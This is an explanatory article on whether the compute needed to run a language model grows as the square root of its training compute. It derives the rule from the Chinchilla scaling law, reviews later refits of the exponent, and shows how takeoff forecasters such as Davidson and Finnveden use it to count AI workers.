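# Does the cost of running an AI model grow as the square root of its training compute?

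## How takeoff models turn compute into a number of AI workers

Some AI forecasters assume that the computation a future model needs to produce one small piece of text will grow as the square root of the computation used to train it. Under this square-root rule, a model trained with 100 times as much computation would need only 10 times as much to run. Forecasters care about the rule because the computation needed to run a model determines how many AI workers a given stock of chips can support. The number of AI workers affects how quickly AI could take over human work and speed up its own development.

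### Training a model and running it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Three English words make roughly four tokens. The model consists of parameters, billions or trillions of numbers that determine which token comes next. To process a token, a computer performs multiplications and additions using these numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP ("floating-point operation"), and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, based on figures in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI.

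Training sets the model's parameters. The developer's computers run the model on a very large body of text, compare its prediction of each token with the actual token, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model. It takes two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, plus some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text the model is processing. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so only these "active" parameters count.) Training takes more, about six FLOP per parameter per token, because the computer must also calculate how to change each parameter.

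Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The training compute would therefore be enough to run the model for 6 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. If training took 100 days, the same chips working at the same efficiency could then produce about 700,000 tokens per second. That is enough to run 70,000 copies of the model at once, each producing ten tokens per second.

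None of those copies needs its own training. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost, comparable to research and development, because it yields parameters that the developer can copy as often as it likes, while inference costs recur with every use. In an article on returns to scale in AI, Epoch AI writes that training a leading model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, while running each instance takes a few dozen. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* estimates a throughput of at least 20 million tokens per second for a model trained on a large fraction of the world's AI chips.

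### Being able to do a task and having the chips to take it over

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from doing a small share of cognitive work to doing all of it. A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how long that period lasts. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures it from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100%. Cognitive tasks here include office work and the thinking part of manual jobs. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

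A takeoff model needs two amounts of compute. The first is the amount it takes to train an AI that can do a given task at all. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20% of them. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms, so part of that increase can come from better algorithms.

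The second amount matters because a capable AI replaces workers only when enough copies of it are running. Davidson distinguishes tasks that AI can "readily perform" from those it can "readily automate". AI can readily perform a task if it is good enough and organisations could profitably rearrange their work around it within a year if they made that a priority. To readily automate the task, there must also be enough compute to run copies in place of every person now doing it. Suppose an AI handles insurance claims as well as trained staff do, and two million people handle claims for a living. If the available chips can run the equivalent of 200,000 claims handlers, AI can perform the task but can take over only a tenth of the work. *GATE* models the range of tasks separately from the amount of AI labour on each task. Economists would call these the extensive and intensive margins.

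In Davidson's simulations, the second requirement seldom delayed automation, because by the time AI could perform a task, there was usually enough compute to automate it. This fits the invented model, where the chips that trained it could run tens of thousands of copies. The number of AI workers still affects output after AI has taken over a task. In a simplified example from Davidson, AI automates half of all tasks. Output doubles straight away, because people can concentrate on the other half. It could rise up to four times further with unlimited AI workers on the automated half, and how much of that further gain arrives depends on how many AIs are running. The same reasoning applies to research, including AI research, where a large AI workforce could feed back into the speed of takeoff.

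### Counting the workers

One piece of accounting turns chips into workers:

> **workers = (FLOP/s available for running models × utilisation) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second of human-equivalent work)**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed they reach in practice. Epoch AI assumed between 5% and 30% in an estimate of how many digital workers one AI company could deploy. Multiplying theoretical speed by utilisation gives the operations the chips actually perform each second. Dividing that by FLOP per token gives tokens per second, and dividing again by the tokens one worker processes per second gives the number of workers. *GATE* uses a more compact version of the same calculation. It divides the compute allotted to a task by the compute the task requires, which rises steeply with the task's difficulty, to get the number of digital workers on that task.

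The last of the four terms is the least certain, since people do not work in tokens. Epoch AI started from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, or just over eight a second. But a model may need more than one token to match a token's worth of human thinking, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that take a person an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on one of these, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Using the second method instead of the first lowers the worker count by a factor of 3 to 33.

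In an example with round, invented numbers, a company has a million chips for running models, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²¹ FLOP/s. At 20% utilisation, the chips deliver 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The 100-billion-parameter model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the company can produce a billion tokens per second. If a human-equivalent worker uses ten tokens per second, the company can run 100 million workers.

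The 100 million figure counts the AI workers running at any one moment. Chips can run 24 hours a day, so a forecaster who compared their daily output with that of people working eight-hour days would get 300 million. More importantly, the copies count as workers only on tasks the model can do, so they would not add to the supply of building site managers if the model lacked the skills for that job.

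### Where the square-root rule enters

For a model that already exists, FLOP per token is a matter of knowing how many active parameters it has. Even this can take some guessing when the developer keeps the figure secret: for GPT-5, Epoch AI supposed between 50 and 300 billion, and so between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token. A takeoff forecaster has a harder problem. The forecast concerns models that nobody has built, and what the forecaster has to go on is a projection of how much compute will go into training them. Something has to connect the two, and the square-root rule does so in one line:

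> **Runtime FLOP per token (F) grows in proportion to the square root of training compute (C), or F ∝ C^0.5.**

The square-root relation is based on the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, under which a developer with more training compute should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. If the invented model grows tenfold, to a trillion parameters, its training text also grows tenfold, to 20 trillion tokens, and training compute rises by a factor of 100, to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute needed to run the model for each token depends only on the number of parameters, so it rises by a factor of 10. Davidson uses the same relation in the other direction, saying that a model ten times bigger might need 100 times the training.

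On the company's million chips, the larger model would run as 10 million workers where the smaller one ran as 100 million. Had the cost of a token risen in step with training compute, there would be only a million. (A worker of the new kind can presumably do things that the old kind could not, so the comparison is one of numbers and not of value.)

A company that can afford 100 times as much training compute will probably also own more chips for running models. If that stock also grows by a factor of 100, the square-root rule gives a billion workers, ten times the original 100 million. If the compute needed to run each worker instead rose in proportion to training compute, the number would stay at 100 million. Under the square-root rule, as long as the chips for training and for running grow together, each generation of models is more capable and can run in greater numbers than the last.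 This is also why larger models trained on more data support more tokens per second in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*.

The exponent matters a great deal over the range that takeoff models cover. Suppose developers increased training compute by Davidson's factor of 10,000 using physical compute alone. Under the square-root rule, each token would then take 100 times as much compute to generate. With an exponent of 1, it would take 10,000 times as much, and the same chips would run a hundredth as many AI workers as under the square-root rule.

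### Why FLOP is an imperfect measure of cost

A chip must fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can do arithmetic with them. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move this data, can limit how fast it produces tokens, just as arithmetic speed can. Two models with the same FLOP per token may therefore differ in chip time and cost per token.

How much damage does this do to the rule? Less than one might expect, at least in the simplest case. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, considers a single chip that runs a model on short texts and uses all the parameters for every token. The time for each step is the longer of two times:

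- the time to read the parameters, which is their size in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth;
- the time to do the arithmetic, which is 2 FLOP × parameters × the number of requests the chip serves together, divided by the chip's FLOP/s.

Serving more requests together spreads each reading of the parameters over more tokens, until arithmetic becomes the limit on speed. The time to read the parameters and the time to do the arithmetic are both proportional to the number of parameters. With the same chip and the same number of requests, a model ten times larger therefore takes ten times as long per token, whichever limit applies. So if FLOP per token grows as the square root of training compute, cost per token does too.

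This result does not hold for long texts, because the chip must also read a stored record of each user's text. The size of that record depends on the length of the text and the design of the model, not simply on the number of parameters. Epoch AI did the calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, with prompts of 8,000 tokens. Arithmetic speed limited how fast the model read the prompt, and memory bandwidth limited how fast it wrote the answer. After fitting the calculation to measurements on real hardware, Epoch AI estimated that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth.

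The worker calculation treats a shortage of bandwidth as low utilisation. This is workable for a single year, but it is risky in a forecast that holds utilisation fixed while the chips change. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) compared the 4.6× growth in capacity for running AI agents with growth of only 2.6× in raw arithmetic capacity. The 4.6× figure is based on an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. A forecaster who had scaled the number of workers by FLOP/s alone would have underestimated it by a factor of about 1.8 at the end of that year. The *Compute Forecast* from the AI 2027 takeoff scenario avoids this problem by calculating the compute for its AI research agents in terms of memory bandwidth.

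## Deriving the square-root rule from the Chinchilla scaling law

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. Both extremes waste compute. The square-root rule comes from working out which size in between is best and how that size changes as training compute grows.

The square-root rule comes from a scaling law, a formula that uses a model's size and the amount of text it trains on to predict how well it will perform. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and then extrapolate to runs too expensive to repeat. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this law to over 400 models they trained at DeepMind. The law is named after Chinchilla, a larger model they trained to test it.

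### From a formula for loss to a square root

Scaling laws measure a model's quality by its loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven.

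The Chinchilla law gives the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

> **L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nothing can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Researchers choose the five numbers E, A, B, α and β to match the losses of their runs. The budget ties N and D together, since training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token:

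> **C = 6ND**

With C fixed, choosing N settles D as well, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

> L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N rises, the size penalty shrinks and the text penalty grows, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

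> −αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N and putting D back gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At the best allocation, then, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens would. (If one of them did more, the developer could gain by moving compute towards it.) Solving for N gives:

> **N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))**, where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Runtime FLOP per token, F, is 2N, so it grows as the same power of training compute as N does, with runtime exponent a = β/(α+β). The exponent for text, β, is in the numerator because a large β makes the text penalty fall quickly, so a modest increase in text is enough and most of a bigger budget can go into a bigger model. When α and β are equal, a is one half, whatever their common value. The square-root rule therefore holds only if the two penalties fall at the same rate.

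Equal exponents also make the best ratio of tokens to parameters the same at every scale, namely (B/A)^(1/α). Only experiments can supply its value, and for Hoffmann and colleagues it came out at about 20. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², and so:

> **F = 2N = 2·√(C/120) ≈ 0.18·√C**

A model that follows this recipe is "Chinchilla-optimal". Three budgets give:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Runtime FLOP per token |
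|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 180 trillion | 1.8 × 10¹³ |

The first row is Chinchilla itself. The other two are close to Hoffmann and colleagues' published projections of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a trillion-parameter model and 1.30 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a ten-trillion-parameter model.

### Three ways of measuring the exponent

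Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the runtime exponent by three methods, using models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, rather than assuming that α and β were equal.

In their first approach, Hoffmann et al. trained models of various sizes, each for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they then found the model size that gave the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

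In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the best size was the one with the lowest loss. This best size grew as compute to the power of 0.49.

The third method, derived above, fits the formula for L(N, D) to the final losses of all the runs. The fit gives α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, and therefore an exponent of 0.46. This is close to the exponents from the other two methods, but the difference matters over a long extrapolation. Under the first method, a ten-trillion-parameter model is optimal at 1.30 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, while under the third it is optimal only at 8.55 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

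For the test, they used the training budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. This was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. They estimated that the best size for this budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

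The formula shows that Gopher was too large for its training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later fitted the formula's coefficients to the same experiments. With those coefficients, Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 and its text penalty is 0.13, while Chinchilla's are both about 0.08, for a lower total. The comparison was strong evidence that developers had been building models too large for their training text. It was much weaker evidence about the exponent, since exponents of 0.46 and 0.50 would both have led to a model far smaller than Gopher.

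### Why an earlier law had a much larger exponent

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues took this to mean that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3, Gopher and several other models of different sizes on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

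An exponent of 0.73 would make future models far more expensive to run than the square-root rule predicts, so it matters why the two results differed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, caused the difference. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run, in a "warm-up", and lower it towards the end. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for these changes in runs of every length.

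Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, settled the matter with over 900 training runs. Their models had from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and their budgets ran from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They began by reproducing the older setup on two collections of web text, and got exponents of 0.84 and 0.86. (The matching figure from 2020 was 0.88. The better-known 0.73 included a correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between one update of its parameters and the next.) Then they corrected the setup step by step:

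1. Kaplan's team had left out the model's final layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token, when counting parameters and compute. The omission is about 10% in the larger models of the experiment and about 90% in the smallest. Counting the layer brought the exponent down to about 0.70.
2. The original warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the whole of the ideal run for some small models. Small models therefore needed extra text just to get past it. A warm-up matched to model size gave an exponent of 0.60.
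3. Lowering the learning rate over the length of each run, the remedy that Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind, moved the exponent only to 0.57.
4. The original batch size left small models with only a few hundred updates. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one further setting for each model size gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.52, even though the learning rate in these runs stayed constant after the warm-up.

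The mistakes that mattered harmed the smallest models most. Such errors are dangerous in a scaling law because they change the slope of the line that researchers then extend to compute budgets thousands of times larger.

### Tests of the exponent since 2022

The third method's exponent of 0.46 did not match the other two, and its fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas Chinchilla had used 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour, and refitted the formula. They got α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives a runtime exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.02, and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

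The original fit was wrong because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best answer. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the published range for the exponent was only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

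Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy in the original data. The published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from the counts implied by the models' published designs. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter in all three, falling by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

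They then introduced errors on purpose. Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changed the ratio but left its trend flat. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model tilted the trend, because a fixed amount is a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a large one. With shifts of up to about 40 million parameters either way, nearly the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. If β stays near 0.37, the runtime exponent ranges from about 0.43 to 0.65. The 2020 study's omission of the final layer was a similar error.

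The training text matters too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of web text, with no significant trend as compute grows. This supports the square-root rule, which requires a constant ratio but not a ratio of 20. Results on computer code are less consistent. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits the Chinchilla formula to 117 runs and finds α = 0.485 and β = 0.298, which gives a runtime exponent of only 0.38, while Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.53 when they applied their second method to code.

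The most direct challenge to a constant ratio is a law called Farseer, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) based on about 1,000 models in *Predictable Scale*. They object that the Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties separately, so that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Farseer lets the benefit of text vary with model size. In tests outside the range of the fitted runs, on models with up to 25.1 billion parameters, its average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

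According to Farseer, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute, and 20 is right only for budgets of around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP. If the amount of training text grows faster than the model, model size must grow more slowly than the square root of compute, so the runtime exponent is below 0.5. Li and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use many more tokens per parameter. This is weak support for a rising ratio, because developers who expect heavy use have a separate reason to train small models for longer, since small models are cheaper to run.

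Two later analyses of the Farseer runs reached different conclusions. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, also let size and text interact, but with a single extra number, k:

> L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The derivation still works, because raising the bracket to a positive power does not move its minimum, but the fitted values of α and β change. On the Farseer runs, the best tokens-per-parameter ratio now falls with compute, as C^−0.11. Two estimates made directly from the measured losses, without any such formula, gave −0.14 and −0.15. Since N times D is proportional to C, these figures correspond to runtime exponents of about 0.56 to 0.58. On a separate set of 134 runs trained by Videau and colleagues, the ratio rises instead, and the fitted α and β give an exponent of about 0.46. They conclude that whether the ratio rises or falls depends on the data and the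 design of the models.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the exponent is exactly one half. In this account, the loss from too little training falls as D^(−1/3) because of the function that turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities. The loss from too small a model has one part inversely proportional to the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) and another inversely proportional to its depth (how many layers it has). The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow together, N grows as the cube of width and this loss falls as N^(−1/3). Both exponents are one third, which makes the runtime exponent one half. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis, but they also grouped the Chinchilla and Farseer runs by compute and found the best model size in each group. In both datasets, the best size grew with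 compute at a rate consistent with a square root.

| Analysis | Training compute of the runs (FLOP) | Runtime exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ | 0.49 |
| Porian and colleagues, all corrections | 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla runs | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ to 1.3 × 10²² | 0.51 |
| Li and colleagues, Farseer runs | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 4.1 × 10²¹ | below 0.5 |
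| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| Liu and Gore, Farseer runs | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 4.1 × 10²¹ | about 0.5 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 9.9 × 10²⁰ | about 0.46 |

The same runs can support exponents below, above and equal to one half, probably because the loss at fixed compute changes so little near the optimal model size. With the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model twice Chinchilla's size, trained with the same compute on half the text, would have a loss only 0.2% higher. Even within the range of the Farseer runs, the Chinchilla formula differs from the measured losses by 0.8% on average, and the formula with k by 0.4%. Errors of that size could easily shift the estimated optimum. The evidence therefore supports an exponent near 0.5 but is not precise enough to determine the second decimal place.

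### What small errors do over a long extrapolation

Suppose a forecaster starts from Chinchilla, at 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and projects a model with 10,000 times the training compute. F then grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power a:

| Runtime exponent | Growth in F | F after the scale-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 63 times | 8.8 × 10¹² |
| 0.50 | 100 times | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 0.55 | 158 times | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
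| 0.73 | 832 times | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Each 0.05 in the exponent changes the predicted compute per token by a factor of about 1.6. The standard error from Besiroglu and colleagues changes it by about 20%, which would make little difference to most takeoff forecasts. The spread between 0.46 and 0.58 matters more, because it changes the prediction by a factor of about three. With the 2020 exponent, each token would take more than eight times as much compute as the square-root rule implies.

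An error in the ratio itself matters less. For any constant ratio r, F is 2·√(C/6r), so a model trained on 11 tokens per parameter instead of 20 takes 35% more compute to run, whatever the training budget. The error cancels if the forecaster starts from an existing model and projects only the growth.

The projected model would take 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, about 450,000 times the largest run in the Chinchilla data. The exponent may not stay constant over that range. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that in their own runs the best model size grew somewhat more slowly at high compute budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. If that slowdown continues, the runtime exponent at the scales that matter to forecasters is lower than the one they measured.

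### Conditions for the square root

Even a perfectly measured exponent would describe future models only if five conditions hold.

- The model is dense, meaning that all its parameters are active for every token, so the same N sets both its loss and its running cost.
- The developer has unlimited fresh text. As Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out, the Chinchilla formula comes from training in which models saw plentiful data only once, and it makes no distinction between new text and repeated text. At 10²⁸ FLOP the rule calls for 180 trillion tokens.
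- All the training compute goes into pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. If some of it goes into later stages, such as training on reasoning problems, model size should follow the smaller pretraining budget and not the total.
- The context, the text the model has to take into account, is short. In the accounting of Kaplan and colleagues, each token costs 2N plus 2 × layers × context length × width, and they could ignore the second part because their contexts were at most 1,024 tokens. For a model of Chinchilla's shape, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the second part would equal the first at a context of roughly 100,000 tokens.
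- The developer wants the lowest loss for a given training compute and gives no weight to the cost of running the model afterwards. Hoffmann and colleagues welcomed Chinchilla's lower running cost as a side benefit, but their calculation has no term for it, and a developer who added one would choose a smaller model.

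## How forecasters have used the rule

When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run the model. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden calculated how much text those chips could produce. He found that the more compute a model took to train, the more copies of it the chips that trained it can run, and so the more text they can produce.

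### The training cluster as a workforce

Finnveden starts with a model of p parameters that takes kp FLOP to process one token, where k is about 2. The developer trains it on m tokens per parameter, or mp tokens in all, with m = 20 for Chinchilla. Each token takes three times as much compute in training as at runtime, so training takes 3 × kp × mp = 3kmp² FLOP. If the run lasts N seconds, the cluster performs 3kmp²/N FLOP per second, and after training it can produce:

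> **tokens per second = (3kmp²/N) ÷ kp = 3mp/N**

That is three times the rate at which the cluster processed tokens during training. The formula is the square-root rule in another form. To train a model ten times larger in the same time, a developer needs a cluster 100 times as powerful, which can then produce ten times as many tokens per second with the larger model. Finnveden calculates that training a model with 100 trillion parameters for a year requires a cluster that can then produce 200 million tokens per second, and that a model with a quadrillion parameters requires one that can produce 2 billion.

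The argument depends heavily on N staying the same. If the developer trained the larger model on a cluster only ten times as powerful, the run would last ten times as long and the cluster could run no more copies than the old one. Finnveden cites an estimate that training runs are unlikely to last more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them. Developers of larger models therefore need more chips working in parallel. The argument also assumes that models will still need a lot of text, since m is in the numerator.

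Finnveden then adds a factor H for the "horizon length", the number of tokens the model processes for each data point it learns from. For ordinary next-token prediction, H is 1. An AI learning to do hour-long tasks might get feedback only at the end of each one, and H would then be the number of tokens it processes in an hour. Training takes 3kmHp² FLOP, and the cluster can produce 3mHp/N tokens per second. For a model with 100 trillion parameters, a three-month training run and an H of one hour, the cluster can produce on the order of a trillion tokens per second.

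With a fixed training budget the effect of H is weaker, because longer tasks force the developer to train a smaller model. Solving for p and multiplying by k gives the runtime FLOP per token:

> **F = kp = √(kC/(3mH))**

Quadrupling H halves F. If H stays constant, F still grows as the square root of training compute, C. But if developers use larger budgets to train on longer tasks, H rises with C and the runtime exponent falls below 0.5. For example, it would be 0.375 if H grew as the fourth root of C.

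### A floor of 23 million tokens per second

To put a number on this, Finnveden estimated that the world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in total, and supposed that people would want to devote at least a quarter of them, 10²¹ FLOP/s, to running human-level AI. The calculation asks how large a model that quarter could train in a year (N = 3 × 10⁷ seconds). It uses m = 20, H = 1 and k = 4, which is the usual 2 FLOP per parameter doubled because chips reach only about half their theoretical speed:

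> 3kmHp² = 10²¹ × N, so p = √(3 × 10²⁸/240) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³
>
> 10²¹ ÷ (4 × 1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 23 million tokens per second

(A later line of the post misprints p as 1.6 × 10¹³, which would give fewer than 16 million.)

Finnveden treats the result as a rough lower bound for any model the world has the chips to train. A model a tenth of the size would take a tenth as much compute per token, so the same chips could produce 230 million tokens per second. A model ten times larger would need a cluster 100 times as powerful to train in a year, and that cluster could also produce 230 million tokens per second. Output is therefore lowest for the largest model that the available chips can train.

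The bound could be too high or too low. Many of the world's chips have too little memory to run such a large model efficiently, and Finnveden thinks a quarter of the total is probably too high. But many chips unsuitable for training could still run the finished model.

A rate of 23 million tokens per second would be equivalent to nearly half a million AIs running at once, each producing 50 tokens per second. *GATE* assumes that about 50,000 people do AI research, which works out to about 460 tokens per second per researcher. These figures are the basis for the post's title. If each token were worth as much as a second of a researcher's thinking, AI would already be doing hundreds of times as much research as people. AI should therefore start to contribute more than people earlier, when a token is worth much less than that. Finnveden acknowledges that this argument holds only if numbers or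 speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they cannot, people would dominate research until AI became good enough, and AI would then overtake them by a wide margin.

### Larger training runs

The same formula can project the workforce for much larger training runs. The table below uses k = 1.5, m = 20 and H = 1.5, with a training run of 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. Each parallel task uses ten tokens per second.

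| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Runtime FLOP per token | Tokens per second | Parallel tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 7.1 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 million | 420,000 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹² | 7.1 × 10¹² | 42 million | 4.2 million |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 7.1 × 10¹³ | 420 million | 42 million |
| 3 × 10³³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 7.1 × 10¹⁵ | 42 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 10³⁶ | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 770 billion | 77 billion |

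Each 100-fold increase in training compute gives ten times as many parallel tasks. Most of the other inputs come under a square root, which reduces the effect of changing them. With k = 2, for instance, every count would be 13% lower. But training time and tokens per second have a proportional effect. If each worker needed 100 tokens per second, the counts in the last column would be a tenth as large.

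The cluster in the last row would have to perform 10²⁹ FLOP/s, which is far beyond anything a developer could build soon. One estimate from 2023, cited in *GATE*, put the limit for all the world's AI hardware at 10²² FLOP/s. The row is useful because 10³⁶ FLOP is Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train AGI. Davidson defines AGI as an AI, or a collection of AIs, that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks.

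### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model is the simulation behind Davidson's estimates of takeoff speed. It tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

> **effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent**

Research improves the first two, and investors raise the third. As effective compute grows, AI can perform more tasks, including tasks in software and hardware research, and this speeds up all three.

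Davidson first estimated that if people's investments alone raised effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, the 10,000-fold increase between the start and end of takeoff would take eight years. He got about 12 years when he accounted more carefully for the limits on investment, and about five when he also let AI automate part of the work. He then ran the full simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

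A separate calculation gives the number of AI workers. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, the model includes assumptions or predictions about when developers first train AGI, how many FLOP/s it takes to run one, and how many FLOP/s are available each year. These give the first year in which the world could run any given number of AGIs. Davidson likes 10 billion as a milestone because the AIs' collective cognitive abilities would by then significantly exceed humanity's.

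The compute needed to run an AGI is a separate quantity in that list, so a forecaster could set it without reference to the size of the training run, for example by using the human brain as a guide. In a footnote on costs, Davidson gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a standard median estimate for the brain, though with doubts about how meaningful the concept is. An Nvidia A100 chip delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and rented for $1 an hour, so running a brain's worth of computation would cost about $10 an hour.

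Davidson does use the Chinchilla relation elsewhere, in estimating how much more training AGI would need than weaker AI. Davidson compares the brains of different animals, and of different people, assuming that a larger brain needs proportionally more training data, so a brain twice the size would need four times as much training compute. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer accepted this assumption for comparisons between species. Monkeys take one or two months to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, while humans, who have many more cortical neurons, take eight. But the reviewer knew of no such evidence for differences between people. Without the extra data, doubling brain size only doubles training compute, and the gap inferred from human brains is half as large in orders of magnitude.

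### Why the counts for AGI differ so much

Estimates of how many AGIs could run on the cluster that trained the first one range from billions to trillions, depending on how the forecaster calculates the compute needed to run each one. The table shows four ways of calculating it for the cluster of 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

| Basis for the runtime cost | FLOP/s per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule, at ten tokens per second | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 77 billion |
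| *GATE*'s default for the hardest tasks | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3 trillion |
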